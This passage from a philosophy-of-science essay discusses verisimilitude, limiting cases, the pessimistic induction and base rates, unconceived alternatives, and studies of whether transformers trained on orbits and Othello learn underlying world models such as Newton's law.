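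Comparing only the true consequences doesn't help. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" has more true consequences than "there are nine planets", so anyone who knew a theory was false could improve it by this measure by adding whatever they liked. The philosopher Niiniluoto recalls that Gerhard Schurz presented a more promising repair in 1986. Schurz proposed counting only *relevant* consequences, which is meant to exclude padded sentences like the ones in the proof. He and Paul Weingartner later developed the idea, but it works best for very simple languages.

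In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) recalls that he accepted the refutation "within minutes". He denied that it damaged his philosophy, because he thought people could talk sensibly about closeness to the truth without a formal definition. His examples included the series of theories from a motionless Earth through Copernicus and Kepler to Newton, and heredity, where he thought Gregor Mendel's ideas were nearer the truth than Charles Darwin's.

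### Counting errors

Tichý suggested measuring how far a theory's picture of the world is from the actual world, and Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie developed this approach. Suppose that weather has only three features: hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error and "cold, dry and still" contains three.

Some claims leave a feature open. "Cold and dry" is compatible with wind, which would make two errors, and with still air, which would make three. Tichý's method takes the average, 2.5. Niiniluoto wanted to reward informative theories, so he proposed adding up the errors in every kind of weather the claim allows, then averaging that total with the lowest error count among them. For "cold and dry", the total is 5 and the lowest count is 2, which gives 3.5.

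| Claim | True? | Distance by Tichý's average | Distance by Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | No | 1 | 1 |
| Hot or cold | Yes | 1.5 | 6 |
| Cold and dry | No | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3 | 3 |

By both measures, the false claim "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than the empty truth "hot or cold", as it should be. But the measures disagree about the last two rows. Adding the false claim that there is no wind to "cold and dry" moves it further from the truth by Tichý's average and closer by Niiniluoto's measure. Niiniluoto's result seems wrong, but Tichý's average is also odd, since it can put a more informative truth further away than a less informative one. Schurz and Weingartner argue that there is no objective way to choose between such measures.

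### Miller's objection

Miller found a deeper problem. Let us call weather *Minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and *Arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. Hot, rainy weather is then Minnesotan, and so is cold, dry weather. We can describe all eight kinds of weather by whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, but the number of errors in a false description can change.

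| Usual description | Errors | Miller's description | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial to us because we define it using "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and would find our word just as artificial.

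Measurements can have the same problem. Suppose two parcels weigh 10 kilograms each. Ann guesses 11 and 11, and Bob guesses 12 and 8, so Ann is closer on both. Now suppose we ask for the weight of the two parcels together, which is 20, and the weight of the two plus a duplicate of the first, which is 30. Ann's guesses imply 22 and 33, and Bob's imply 20 and 32, so Bob is closer on both. These two weights contain the same information as the original two.

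One reply to Miller is that some properties are more real than others. Rain wets the ground whether the day is hot or cold, but Minnesotan weather has no effect of its own. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we learn from developed science which properties are genuine. But then we cannot estimate how close a theory is to the truth until we know which properties to count. Suppose we learn only that it is raining, and that heat and wind are each as likely as not. In the usual vocabulary, we should expect one error from "cold, rainy and windy" and two from "cold, dry and still". In Miller's, we should expect 1.5 from each, so learning about the rain gives us no reason to prefer either.

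Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities, so Miller has not translated anything. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, defends Tichý by comparing the vocabularies to metres and yards. If two people guess a distance in different units, we have to convert their guesses to one unit before we compare them, and nobody expects the numbers to stay the same. The comparison is not close enough, because converting metres to yards never changes which of two guesses is better, whereas Miller's restatement does.

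The reply that appeals to real properties is stronger, but the parcel example shows its limits, because the combined weight of two parcels is as real as the weight of either one. We can still compare theories for a stated purpose. Ann's guesses are better for someone carrying the parcels one at a time, and Bob's are better for someone loading both into a lift.

### How general relativity becomes Newton's law

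Physicists often avoid the general problem by showing that an old theory is a *limiting case* of a new one, meaning that the new theory's equations approach the old ones as some quantity shrinks towards zero. For example, general relativity reduces to Newton's law of gravity when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly.

In general relativity, a clock runs slow if it is moving or if it is near a heavy body. A falling body takes the path on which a clock travelling with it would record the most time, compared with slightly different paths between the same two events. Let *t* be the time on a clock at rest far from the Sun, and *τ* the time on a clock that travels with a planet. If the planet is at distance *r* from the Sun and moves at speed *v*, then

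(*dτ*/*dt*)² ≈ 1 − 2*GM*/(*rc*²) − *v*²/*c*²

where *G*, *M* and *c* are Newton's constant, the Sun's mass and the speed of light. Newton's law follows in four steps:

1. For Mercury, *GM*/(*rc*²) is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and *v*²/*c*² is about the same. The equation leaves out only terms that multiply two such quantities together, which are tens of millions of times smaller.
2. When *s* is tiny, the square root of 1 − *s* is very nearly 1 − *s*/2. So *dτ*/*dt* ≈ 1 − (*GM*/*r* + ½*v*²)/*c*².
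3. The planet's clock therefore records the most time on the path that makes the total of *GM*/*r* + ½*v*², added up over the journey, as small as possible.
4. By a standard result in calculus, a path does this if the planet's acceleration equals the rate at which *GM*/*r* changes with distance. That rate is −*GM*/*r*², and the minus sign means that the acceleration is towards the Sun.

This is Newton's law, although the derivation contains no force. The derivation explains why Newton's theory predicted so well, and the omitted terms give the expected size of its error. For Mercury, they amount to a few parts in a hundred million of Newton's acceleration, enough to produce the extra advance of the perihelion that Einstein calculated.

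Newton's law of gravity is accurate only when gravity is weak and objects move much more slowly than light. Gravity is weak at the edge of the Sun, where *GM*/(*rc*²) is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but starlight passing there moves too fast for the law to be accurate. Applied to a particle moving at the speed of light, Newton's law gives a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds, half of what Einstein predicted. At the surface of a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, *GM*/(*rc*²) is nearly 0.2 and Newton's law is not even roughly right.

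### Kuhn's objection

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn denied that derivations like this recover Newton's theory, arguing that they recover equations that look like Newton's but mean something else. Mass is conserved in Newton's theory, but in Einstein's it can turn into energy. For example, when hydrogen and oxygen combine to form 18 grams of water, they release heat, and by Einstein's theory the water then has about 3 billionths of a gram less mass than the gases had. Newton's concept of mass does not allow any loss, even one too small for a chemist to weigh.

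Realists can answer with the causal theory of reference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this theory, a scientific term refers to whatever causes the effects that people introduced it to explain. Newton and Einstein could then both use "mass" to refer to whatever makes bodies hard to accelerate, while disagreeing about its properties. But the theory lets terms refer too easily. If "phlogiston" meant whatever is responsible for burning, it would refer to oxygen, and Stahl would have been right that phlogiston exists.

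Tichý's reply to Miller makes Kuhn's objection harder to resist. If vocabularies with different basic terms describe different possibilities, then classical and relativistic mass are different concepts, even where we can convert one into the other. A philosopher who answers Miller this way can no longer use the easiest method of comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's.

Kuhn was right that the limit leaves out some of what Newton believed, such as a force acting instantly across empty space. But to explain Newton's success, we need only show that the accelerations he calculated are close to those Einstein's theory gives, and the derivation shows this whatever "mass" means in each theory. Kuhn's objection is more damaging to the claim that Newton's theory as a whole was approximately true.

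### Believing only the equations

Some realists accept this and trust only the relations the equations express. Henri Poincaré took this position in 1900, when French writers were calling science bankrupt because its theories never lasted. He argued that equations such as Fresnel's, which physicists kept after they gave up the ether, describe real relations between things whose nature we cannot know.

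John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 as *structural realism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, it answers both sides of the realism debate. A theory's success is no miracle if its structure is right, and abandoning the ether does not matter if accepting the theory never required believing in it. Fresnel's equations are an unusually good example because they survived unchanged. Newton's equations survived only as a limiting case, so a structural realist can claim only that their structure was approximately right.

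The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann disagreed with those who wanted to keep a theory's equations and discard the rest. He pointed out that physicists had used assumptions about atoms to derive some of the equations, and that if the history of science was a reason to distrust hypotheses, it was a reason to distrust equations too. Atoms turned out to exist, so the objects a theory describes, as well as the relations between them, can survive a change of theory.

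The mathematician Max Newman raised the best-known objection in 1928, against a similar view of Bertrand Russell's. Suppose all we know about three hidden objects is that *some* relation puts them in order. Any three objects satisfy that, because we can list their names, and the order of the list is a relation. So we know only that there are at least three objects. In the same way, if we learn from a theory only that hidden things stand in some relations with a certain structure, we learn almost nothing except how many things there are.

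Frigg and Votsis (2011) treat this as the main objection to structural realism about knowledge. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis replies that Newman has not shown such claims to be uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. A structural realist could also insist that the relations be real ones, such as causing or being heavier than, and not mere lists. Miller's critics gave the same answer when they ruled out "Minnesotan", and it has the same drawback here, since we would have to know something about the nature of the hidden relations, which structural realists wanted to avoid claiming.

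### Which old theories are limiting cases

The false theories in the earlier cases differ widely in how they are related to their successors.

| Old theory | Successor | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's gravity | General relativity | Limiting case, for weak gravity and low speeds |
| Ptolemy's directions for the planets | Kepler's laws | Limiting case, for nearly circular orbits, after a change of viewpoint from the Sun to the Earth |
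| Carnot's conservation of heat in engines | Thermodynamics | Limiting case, for small differences of temperature |
| Fresnel's formula for light in moving water | Special relativity | Limiting case, for slowly moving water |
| Fresnel's equations for reflected light | Maxwell's theory | The same equations, with a different meaning |
| Phlogiston | Oxygen | Translation: "loses phlogiston" becomes "gains oxygen" |
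| Miasma | Germ theory | None; the two agree where filth fouls the air and the water together |
| Humours | Modern medicine | None |
| Vulcan | General relativity | None; the planet does not exist |

Carnot's case is less obvious than Newton's. A perfect engine working between 100°C and 99°C turns only 1/373 of its heat into work and releases the other 99.7 percent. As the temperature difference shrinks, Carnot's assumption that the engine uses up no heat comes as close to the truth as we like, but the idea that heat is a fluid does not become any more accurate.

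Translating phlogiston theory into modern terms is weaker than deriving it as a limiting case. The translation shows why the theory got the pattern of reactions right, but there is no quantity we can shrink to make Stahl's account of the weights correct too.

Humoral medicine is not a limiting case of modern physiology. It had no equations to recover, and no quantity in modern physiology can be shrunk to yield four balanced fluids. It could still count as partly true if we counted its errors, as in the weather example, since humoral physicians were right that diseases have natural causes. But that truth does not explain why purges containing colchicine relieved gout, and nothing in the theory of humours corresponds even approximately to colchicine.

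## Does the record of false theories count against present ones?

We can judge how close Newton's law of gravity came to the truth by comparing it with general relativity. General relativity has no successor yet, so we can't judge it the same way, but we can look at what became of earlier theories that were just as successful in their day. In 1981 Laudan used their record to attack the realist claim that a successful theory is probably close to the truth.

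### Laudan's argument

Laudan's main argument has three steps:

1. A theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If nothing like a gene existed, no theory of genes would be close to the truth, however well it did in tests.
2. Many past theories were successful although their central terms referred to nothing.
3. So a theory's success does not entitle us to conclude that it is approximately true.

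He listed twelve theories to support step 2. They include phlogiston, caloric, the humours, two versions of the ether, the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, the "vital forces" of early physiology, and the spontaneous generation of living things. He thought that for every highly successful theory whose terms do refer, one could find "half a dozen" successful ones whose terms do not. He introduced this ratio with "I daresay" and did not count cases.

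Laudan also gave examples of successful theories that described real things but got them badly wrong. Between about 1920 and 1960, geologists explained a great deal while denying that continents move sideways. Some realists reply that they trust only mature sciences. Laudan answered that the ether belonged to mathematical physics, which is mature if any science is.

Philosophers have read the argument in two ways. Some read it as the pessimistic induction, which infers that most present theories are false because most successful past ones were. Others treat the past theories as counterexamples to the supposed link between success and truth, which doesn't show how many present theories are false. The ratio of six to one matters only to the first reading.

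The induction seems to undermine itself, because we usually call past theories false on the grounds that present ones contradict them. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* describes a version that avoids this problem. Suppose that most present theories are true. Then most past theories were false, since they differ from present ones in important ways. By induction, most present theories are false, which contradicts the supposition. Some past theories can be shown false without relying on later ones. The Moon's apparent size was enough to show that Ptolemy's model of it was wrong.

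### How often is a successful theory true?

Success can be a good test of truth even if most successful theories are false. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories and 1 in 50 is true. Every true theory succeeds, and so do 5 percent of the false ones.

1. There are 20 true theories, and all 20 succeed.
2. There are 980 false theories, and 49 of them succeed.
3. Of the 69 successful theories, 20 are true, which is 29 percent.

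Success has raised a theory's chance of being true from 2 percent to 29 percent, yet most successful theories are false because there were so many false ones to start with. In general, if a fraction *b* of all theories are true, *t* is the fraction of true theories that succeed and *f* is the fraction of false ones that succeed, then

Pr(true | successful) = *bt*/(*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Statisticians call *b* the *base rate*. The philosopher Peter Lewis used this kind of reasoning in 2001 to argue that Laudan's examples do not show that success is an unreliable sign of truth. Wray (2011), in *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate*, replied that the same reasoning gives realists little support.

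| Source of the numbers | True theories | True ones that succeed | False ones that succeed | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 in 50 | 100% | 5% | 29% |
| Lewis | 1 in 25 | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| Wray | 1 in 10 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Example above, with a higher base rate | 1 in 2 | 100% | 5% | 95% |

Lewis chose his numbers to produce Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to each successful true one. Wray accepts the calculation but points out that realists need most successful theories to be true. He adds that his own numbers, though more generous, give a successful theory only a 50% chance of being true.

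It is easy to ignore base rates, and Wray himself does so. He imagines a pregnancy test that gives a false positive 1 time in 100 and a false negative 1 time in 20, and concludes that a woman who tests positive can be 99 percent sure she is pregnant. If only 1 in 100 of the women who take the test are pregnant, she can be only 49 percent sure.

Lewis also argued that if both error rates are low and most current theories are successful, most current theories must be true. This is correct if "current theories" means everything that scientists now propose, including the ideas they are about to discard, but not if it means the theories in textbooks. Theories get into textbooks because they succeeded, so most of them would be successful even if most were false.

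Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument also leaves out the base rate. It moves from "a false theory would rarely succeed" to "a successful theory is rarely false", but in the first row of the table the first claim is true and the second is false. Psillos answered that we can sometimes properly ignore base rates, but *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* examines his cases and finds the defence inadequate.

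Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann have proposed estimating the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. Suppose again that all true theories succeed and 5 percent of false ones do. If half of the theories physicists propose in some field succeed, about 47 percent must be true, since false theories alone could not produce so many successes. A successful theory in that field would have about a 95 percent chance of being true. Florian Boge objected in 2020 that success rates may not reveal base rates, and philosophers were still arguing about this in 2025. The calculation also depends on how often false theories succeed, which realists and their critics disagree about.

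### Mizrahi's random samples

Laudan chose his examples to make a case, so they may not be typical. Mizrahi (2012), in *The Pessimistic Induction*, drew theories at random instead. He searched Oxford dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, and a companion to the history of science, for the word "theory", then used a random number generator to pick 40 of the 124 results. Scientists had abandoned 15 percent of these theories. Adding the theories still in dispute brought the figure to 27 percent, which is far too low to support the induction.

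The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) welcomes the attempt to collect data but raises several doubts. Three of the four books are guides to present science, so there is little reason for them to mention discarded theories. Recent theories have had less time to fail. Many of the 40 may not be the fundamental theories that the realism debate is usually about. And if even 15 percent of such theories are false, a successful false theory is hardly a miracle.

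Later, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi sampled 40 things that theories posit and counted 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned and 5 as debated. But the accepted ones include "ion", "ion pair", "radical ion", "polar bond" and "covalent bonds". These all depend on much the same account of atoms, so if that account were wrong, many of them would fail together.

A more basic problem with both samples is that Mizrahi measured how many of the theories in today's reference books scientists have already given up, while the pessimist wants to know how many they will give up. A dictionary of chemistry from 1800 would have listed caloric as an accepted substance, and a sample from it would have made the chemistry of the time look secure.

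### Has science grown too much for the old cases to matter?

Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, argues that Laudan's cases are too old to count for much. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If it doubles every *d* years, the share of all articles that scientists published in the last *y* years is

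1 − 2^(−*y*/*d*)

By this measure, scientists have done at least 95 percent of their work since 1915 and at least 80 percent since 1950. Every theory on Laudan's list was rejected before then. Fahrbach thinks more work means more and better tests, so we should give the recent past far more weight. He claims the most successful theories have hardly changed in the last 50 to 80 years. His examples include evolution, the 92 natural chemical elements, and the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease.

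Wray replied that earlier scientists could have said the same. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven eighths of it will always have been done in the last 60 years. A physicist in 1890 could have pointed out that scientists had done seven eighths of their work since 1830, and that physicists had kept Newton's law of gravity and the ether that carried light since then. He would have been wrong to conclude that both were safe.

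Fahrbach could answer that the total amount of testing matters, not the share. By the figures he cites, scientists had published about 2 million articles by 1900 and at least 60 million by 2010. But the number of articles may be a poor measure of the amount of testing. Staša Milojević found in 2015 that the number of new concepts in the scientific literature grows only linearly, although the number of articles grows exponentially. Fahrbach leaves it to later work to show that more articles make the best theories better supported.

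His examples also include claims that would not worry most of Laudan's allies, such as the claim that there have been many ice ages. Laudan's example of the theory that continents are fixed is a recent exception, because geologists gave it up only in the 1960s. But Fahrbach allows for one or two such exceptions, and nobody has produced a long list of them.

The induction works better within a narrow field where we can count similar cases. Fahrbach describes a review of 49 clinical studies, each cited more than 1,000 times, that all reported that a treatment worked. Later studies of similar or better quality contradicted 16 percent of them and found weaker effects than another 16 percent had reported. A doctor therefore has good reason to discount a new study of this kind somewhat, but these results aren't evidence about whether atoms exist.

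Roush argues in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction* that earlier scientists' failures should lower our confidence only if their unreliability is relevant to ours, and that the difference between their methods and ours weakens that relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a sweeping induction would make new evidence pointless, because no test could improve a theory's chances. These replies are convincing against the claim that most present theories are false, but they leave open the weaker claim that some are false and we don't know which.

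### Which parts of a theory did the work?

If the past theories are counterexamples, it doesn't matter how typical they are. Selective realists answer that the false parts of those theories did not produce their successes. Psillos counts a premise as indispensable if the prediction fails without it and no available alternative could replace it. The alternative must fit the theory's other assumptions and must not be ad hoc. Carnot's false premise about heat is indispensable by this test.

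Timothy Lyons objects that the word "available" is too vague, since it does not specify who must have had the alternative, or when. He would give credit to every claim that the scientist actually used in the derivation. On that rule, some false claims deserve credit. In 1609 Kepler inferred that the Sun spins from his false claim that it sends out a force that sweeps the planets round. Within a few years astronomers saw sunspots move across the Sun's face and confirmed that it spins.

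Vickers and Alai repair the test by asking whether a weaker claim, contained in the original, would have been enough to yield the prediction. Kepler's claim contains a weaker one, that whatever makes the planets go round also makes the Sun spin in the same direction. This still yields the prediction and is close to the truth, because the Sun and planets formed from one rotating cloud. So Kepler's success gives no support to the sweeping force. Vickers adds that a realist who only wants to answer a counterexample can stop there and need not say which parts of the theory deserve belief.

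This repair makes realism easier to defend but also reduces what it claims. The weakest claim that yields a prediction is the prediction itself, so if we keep weakening the claim, we end up believing only what we can observe, as van Fraassen recommends. Realists need a reason to stop earlier, and they can say that the weaker claim must still explain the prediction, as Kepler's does.

Stanford makes a different objection, that realists use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise that the two match. Psillos replies that these are separate questions, and that we can find the parts that produced the success by examining the old derivation without looking at the theory that replaced it. This works in some cases, such as the bright spot, but the method is much harder to apply to a formula for the light from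 hydrogen.

### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

Hydrogen gives off light of a few definite colours. In 1913 Bohr explained these by supposing that its electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits and gives off light when it drops from one to another. But under close inspection the red line is two lines, a feature called *fine structure*. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived it as follows:

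1. The electron moves round the nucleus on an ellipse, as a planet moves round the Sun.
2. It travels fast enough for special relativity to matter, so the ellipse slowly turns, as Mercury's does.
3. Only certain ellipses are possible. Two whole numbers fix them: *n*, which mainly determines the size, and *k*, which runs from 1 to *n* and measures how round the ellipse is.

The electron's energy, including the energy *mc*² that it has at rest, is then

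*E* = *mc*²/√(1 + *α*²/(*n* − *k* + √(*k*² − *α*²))²)

where *m* is the electron's mass, *c* is the speed of light and *α*, about 1/137, measures the strength of electrical attraction. Because *α* is so small, this is very nearly

*E* ≈ *mc*² − (13.6/*n*²)(1 + (*α*²/*n*²)(*n*/*k* − ¾))

with the second term in electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to atoms. When *n* is 2, *k* can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by 3.4 × *α*²/4, or 0.000045 electronvolts. That splits the red line by about one part in 40,000. In ionised helium the splitting is 16 times as large, and Friedrich Paschen's measurements of it in 1916 agreed well with Sommerfeld's theory.

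Electrons don't move on ellipses, because they have no definite paths inside atoms. They also have a property called *spin*, which nobody had thought of in 1916. Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 takes account of both facts. When Walter Gordon and Charles Galton Darwin solved it for hydrogen that year, they got Sommerfeld's formula exactly, although *k* now had a different meaning that involved spin.

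The agreement depends on two errors that cancel. If we replace the orbits with waves but leave out spin, the formula has *k* − ½ where Sommerfeld had *k*. The gap for *n* = 2 is then 8/3 times as large as his, which is far too large. Adding spin shifts the number by another half and makes it whole again. So a physicist who corrected only Sommerfeld's mistake about orbits would have had a truer theory that made worse predictions.

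Vickers argues that realists can still explain the success because enough of the relevant structure carries over from Sommerfeld's theory to Dirac's. Both theories use relativity's relation between energy and momentum, the same law of attraction, and whole numbers that restrict the motion. This explains why the two formulas look so alike, but not why the whole numbers match, since they describe an orbit in Sommerfeld's theory and combine wave motion with spin in Dirac's. Sommerfeld also could not have weakened his premises to true ones and still got the right numbers. "The electron follows an ellipse" implies weaker claims about the electron's momentum, but without spin, those claims give the right numbers only if we keep his mistake.

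This is a counterexample to the claim that exact, detailed success always comes from nearly true premises. But it would not have misled a physicist who required several kinds of success. By the early 1920s the same orbits had given the wrong energies for ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and could not explain why many spectral lines split as they do in a magnetic field. The formula is also not exactly right. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that two states of hydrogen differ in energy by about a tenth of the fine-structure gap, although Dirac's theory gives them the same energy.

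### Theories nobody has thought of

Stanford's own argument, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), is an induction about scientists rather than theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. This method finds the true theory only if they have thought of it, and Stanford argues that they repeatedly had not. The evidence they had would have supported some later theory about as well, but no one had thought of that theory yet. He calls such theories *unconceived alternatives*.

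One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and build the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material, with nothing passing from the parent's limbs or organs to the child.

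Suppose a scientist knows of three theories and thinks each equally likely. An experiment rules out two of them, so she becomes certain of the third. Now suppose she had also allowed a 1 in 4 chance that the truth was something nobody had thought of, leaving a 1 in 4 chance for each of the three theories. If the unknown theory would have predicted the result as well as the remaining theory did, each now has a 1 in 2 chance of being true.

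Stanford avoids some of the trouble with counting theories by comparing how scientists reasoned in different periods. Realists reply that there are now far more scientists, with more varied training, so they should miss fewer alternatives. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may discourage researchers from pursuing unusual ideas. Neither side has measured how often present scientists overlook a serious alternative, and it is hard to see how either could.

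The argument is also stronger against theories that scientists accepted mainly by eliminating rivals. Newtonians in 1860, for example, preferred to assume there was unseen matter near Mercury when nobody had a better law of gravity. The argument is weaker where several independent methods lead to the same result. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin had collected many such methods for calculating the number of atoms in a given amount of matter, and an unconceived alternative would have to explain why they all agreed.

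### Do theories succeed because the failures are gone?

Van Fraassen explains the success of scientific theories by saying that scientists discard those that predict badly. This explanation does not require the survivors to be true. He compares a theory to a mouse that runs from a cat. We can explain why the mouse runs without supposing that it correctly perceives the cat as an enemy, because mice that did not run left few descendants. Lewis's numbers, as Wray uses them, illustrate how such selection could work. Only one of the 97 theories that fail the test of success is true, so scientists lose little by discarding them all, but 24 of the 28 survivors are false.

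Selection explains a past record better than it explains continued success. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the winners of ten matches. On average, one of them will get all ten right by luck. If we select her for her perfect record, we should still expect her to get only about five of the next ten right. Physicists had kept the wave theory of light because it fitted the patterns they knew. It then correctly predicted a bright spot that nobody had used in selecting it, which we would not expect if its past success had been luck.

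Van Fraassen can answer that the surviving theories have captured real regularities in what we observe, and that these regularities will continue. Ptolemy's equant captured one, since Mars does move almost uniformly as seen from a point near the one he chose. Realists then ask why the regularity holds. For Mars, Kepler's laws explain it without an equant.

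## Neural networks that predict orbits without the law of gravity

Training a *neural network* is much like the selection of theories that van Fraassen describes. A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training changes these numbers little by little to improve the program's predictions, but it does not check whether the network is right about anything else.

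*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts planetary orbits as accurately as Kepler's laws do also learns Newton's law of gravity.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their star every week or every six months. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind chatbots, with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. Transformers usually work with a fixed vocabulary of symbols, called *tokens*, so the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

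On solar systems that were not in the training data, the network's predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. A hundred steps ahead, the network's average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

So the network had not simply overfitted its training data. But it was predicting the same kind of fact it was trained on, so its success would not pass Alai's stricter test for novel predictions. Vafa and colleagues wanted to test it on a different kind of fact.

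### The inductive bias probe

A learning system's *inductive bias* is the way it tends to generalise from limited data. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics and sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will look for a rule that connects it to the *state* of the solar system, which consists of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The *inductive bias probe* tests whether a network also generalises from the state.

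The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler case that the researchers also tried, in which a walker moves along a line of five squares. The network sees only lists of moves. If the walker starts on the first square, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second. The probe then works like this:

1. Label each square 0 or 1 at random.
2. Take a network already trained to predict the walker's moves. Show it 100 lists, with the label of the square where each one ends, and train it a little further on these. Researchers call this extra training *fine-tuning*.
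3. Ask it to label new lists.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Check whether lists that end on the same square get the same label, and whether lists that end on different squares tend to get different ones.

A network that generalises from the walker's square would score 1 on both checks, and an uninformative one would score 0. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

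For orbits, the researchers replaced the labels with numbers calculated from the state. They compared the network with an *oracle*, a simple program given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Asking for the force

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network could predict forces. They fine-tuned it on 1 percent of the force vectors for the planets in our solar system and had it predict the rest. The vectors should point at the Sun, with lengths that follow Newton's law, but the network predicted them poorly.

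The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. They took five samples of its predictions and ran a *symbolic regression* on each, which is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. If *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ the star's mass and *r* the distance between them, the results included these:

| Source | Strength of the force is proportional to |
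|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| First sample | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Second sample | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |

When a planet's distance from a Sun-mass star increases from 1 to 2 astronomical units, the first sample's formula makes the force about 25% stronger, while Newton's law makes it four times weaker. The second formula omits distance and gives practically the same force for all the simulated planets, because their masses were at most a thousandth of the Sun's.

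Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions had followed a single strange law, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. It seems more likely that no short formula fitted the predictions.

The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method can work. But the oracle had an advantage because it was given the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so positions gave the network almost no information about it. The researchers partly made up for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. From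 that network, the search produced *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which does weaken with distance, but between 10 and 20 astronomical units it falls by a factor of 22,000, while Newton's force falls by a factor of 4.

### Wrong boards and legal moves

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time.

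When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the real one. In the probe, all five types of network were also worse at telling two boards apart if the boards had the same legal moves. The networks had kept the information they needed for the next move but lost some other information about the board.

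A transformer trained on Othello games retained some information about the board. After fine-tuning, it could tell which player had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for a transformer that had never been trained on the games.

An appendix describes a small test of three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the missing numbers. The masses do not change within a solar system, so anyone who guessed the inverse-square law could have calculated every missing number from a single known one. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law appears many times in the text that language models learn from, so they probably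 failed to recognize that it applied. Companies have since released much more capable models.

### How the coordinates were encoded

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random when training begins, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

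To test how well the network had learned this, Liu and colleagues used a *linear probe*, which finds the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that comes closest to each bin's true coordinate. The best sums had an *R*² of about 0.86. When they used these sums to redraw a circular orbit, it came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without a good map, a network cannot calculate the distance, which it needs to calculate the force. The network predicted positions so well that it must have encoded them fairly exactly, but not in a form that a weighted sum could recover.

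Fewer bins helped. In experiments with simpler data, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15

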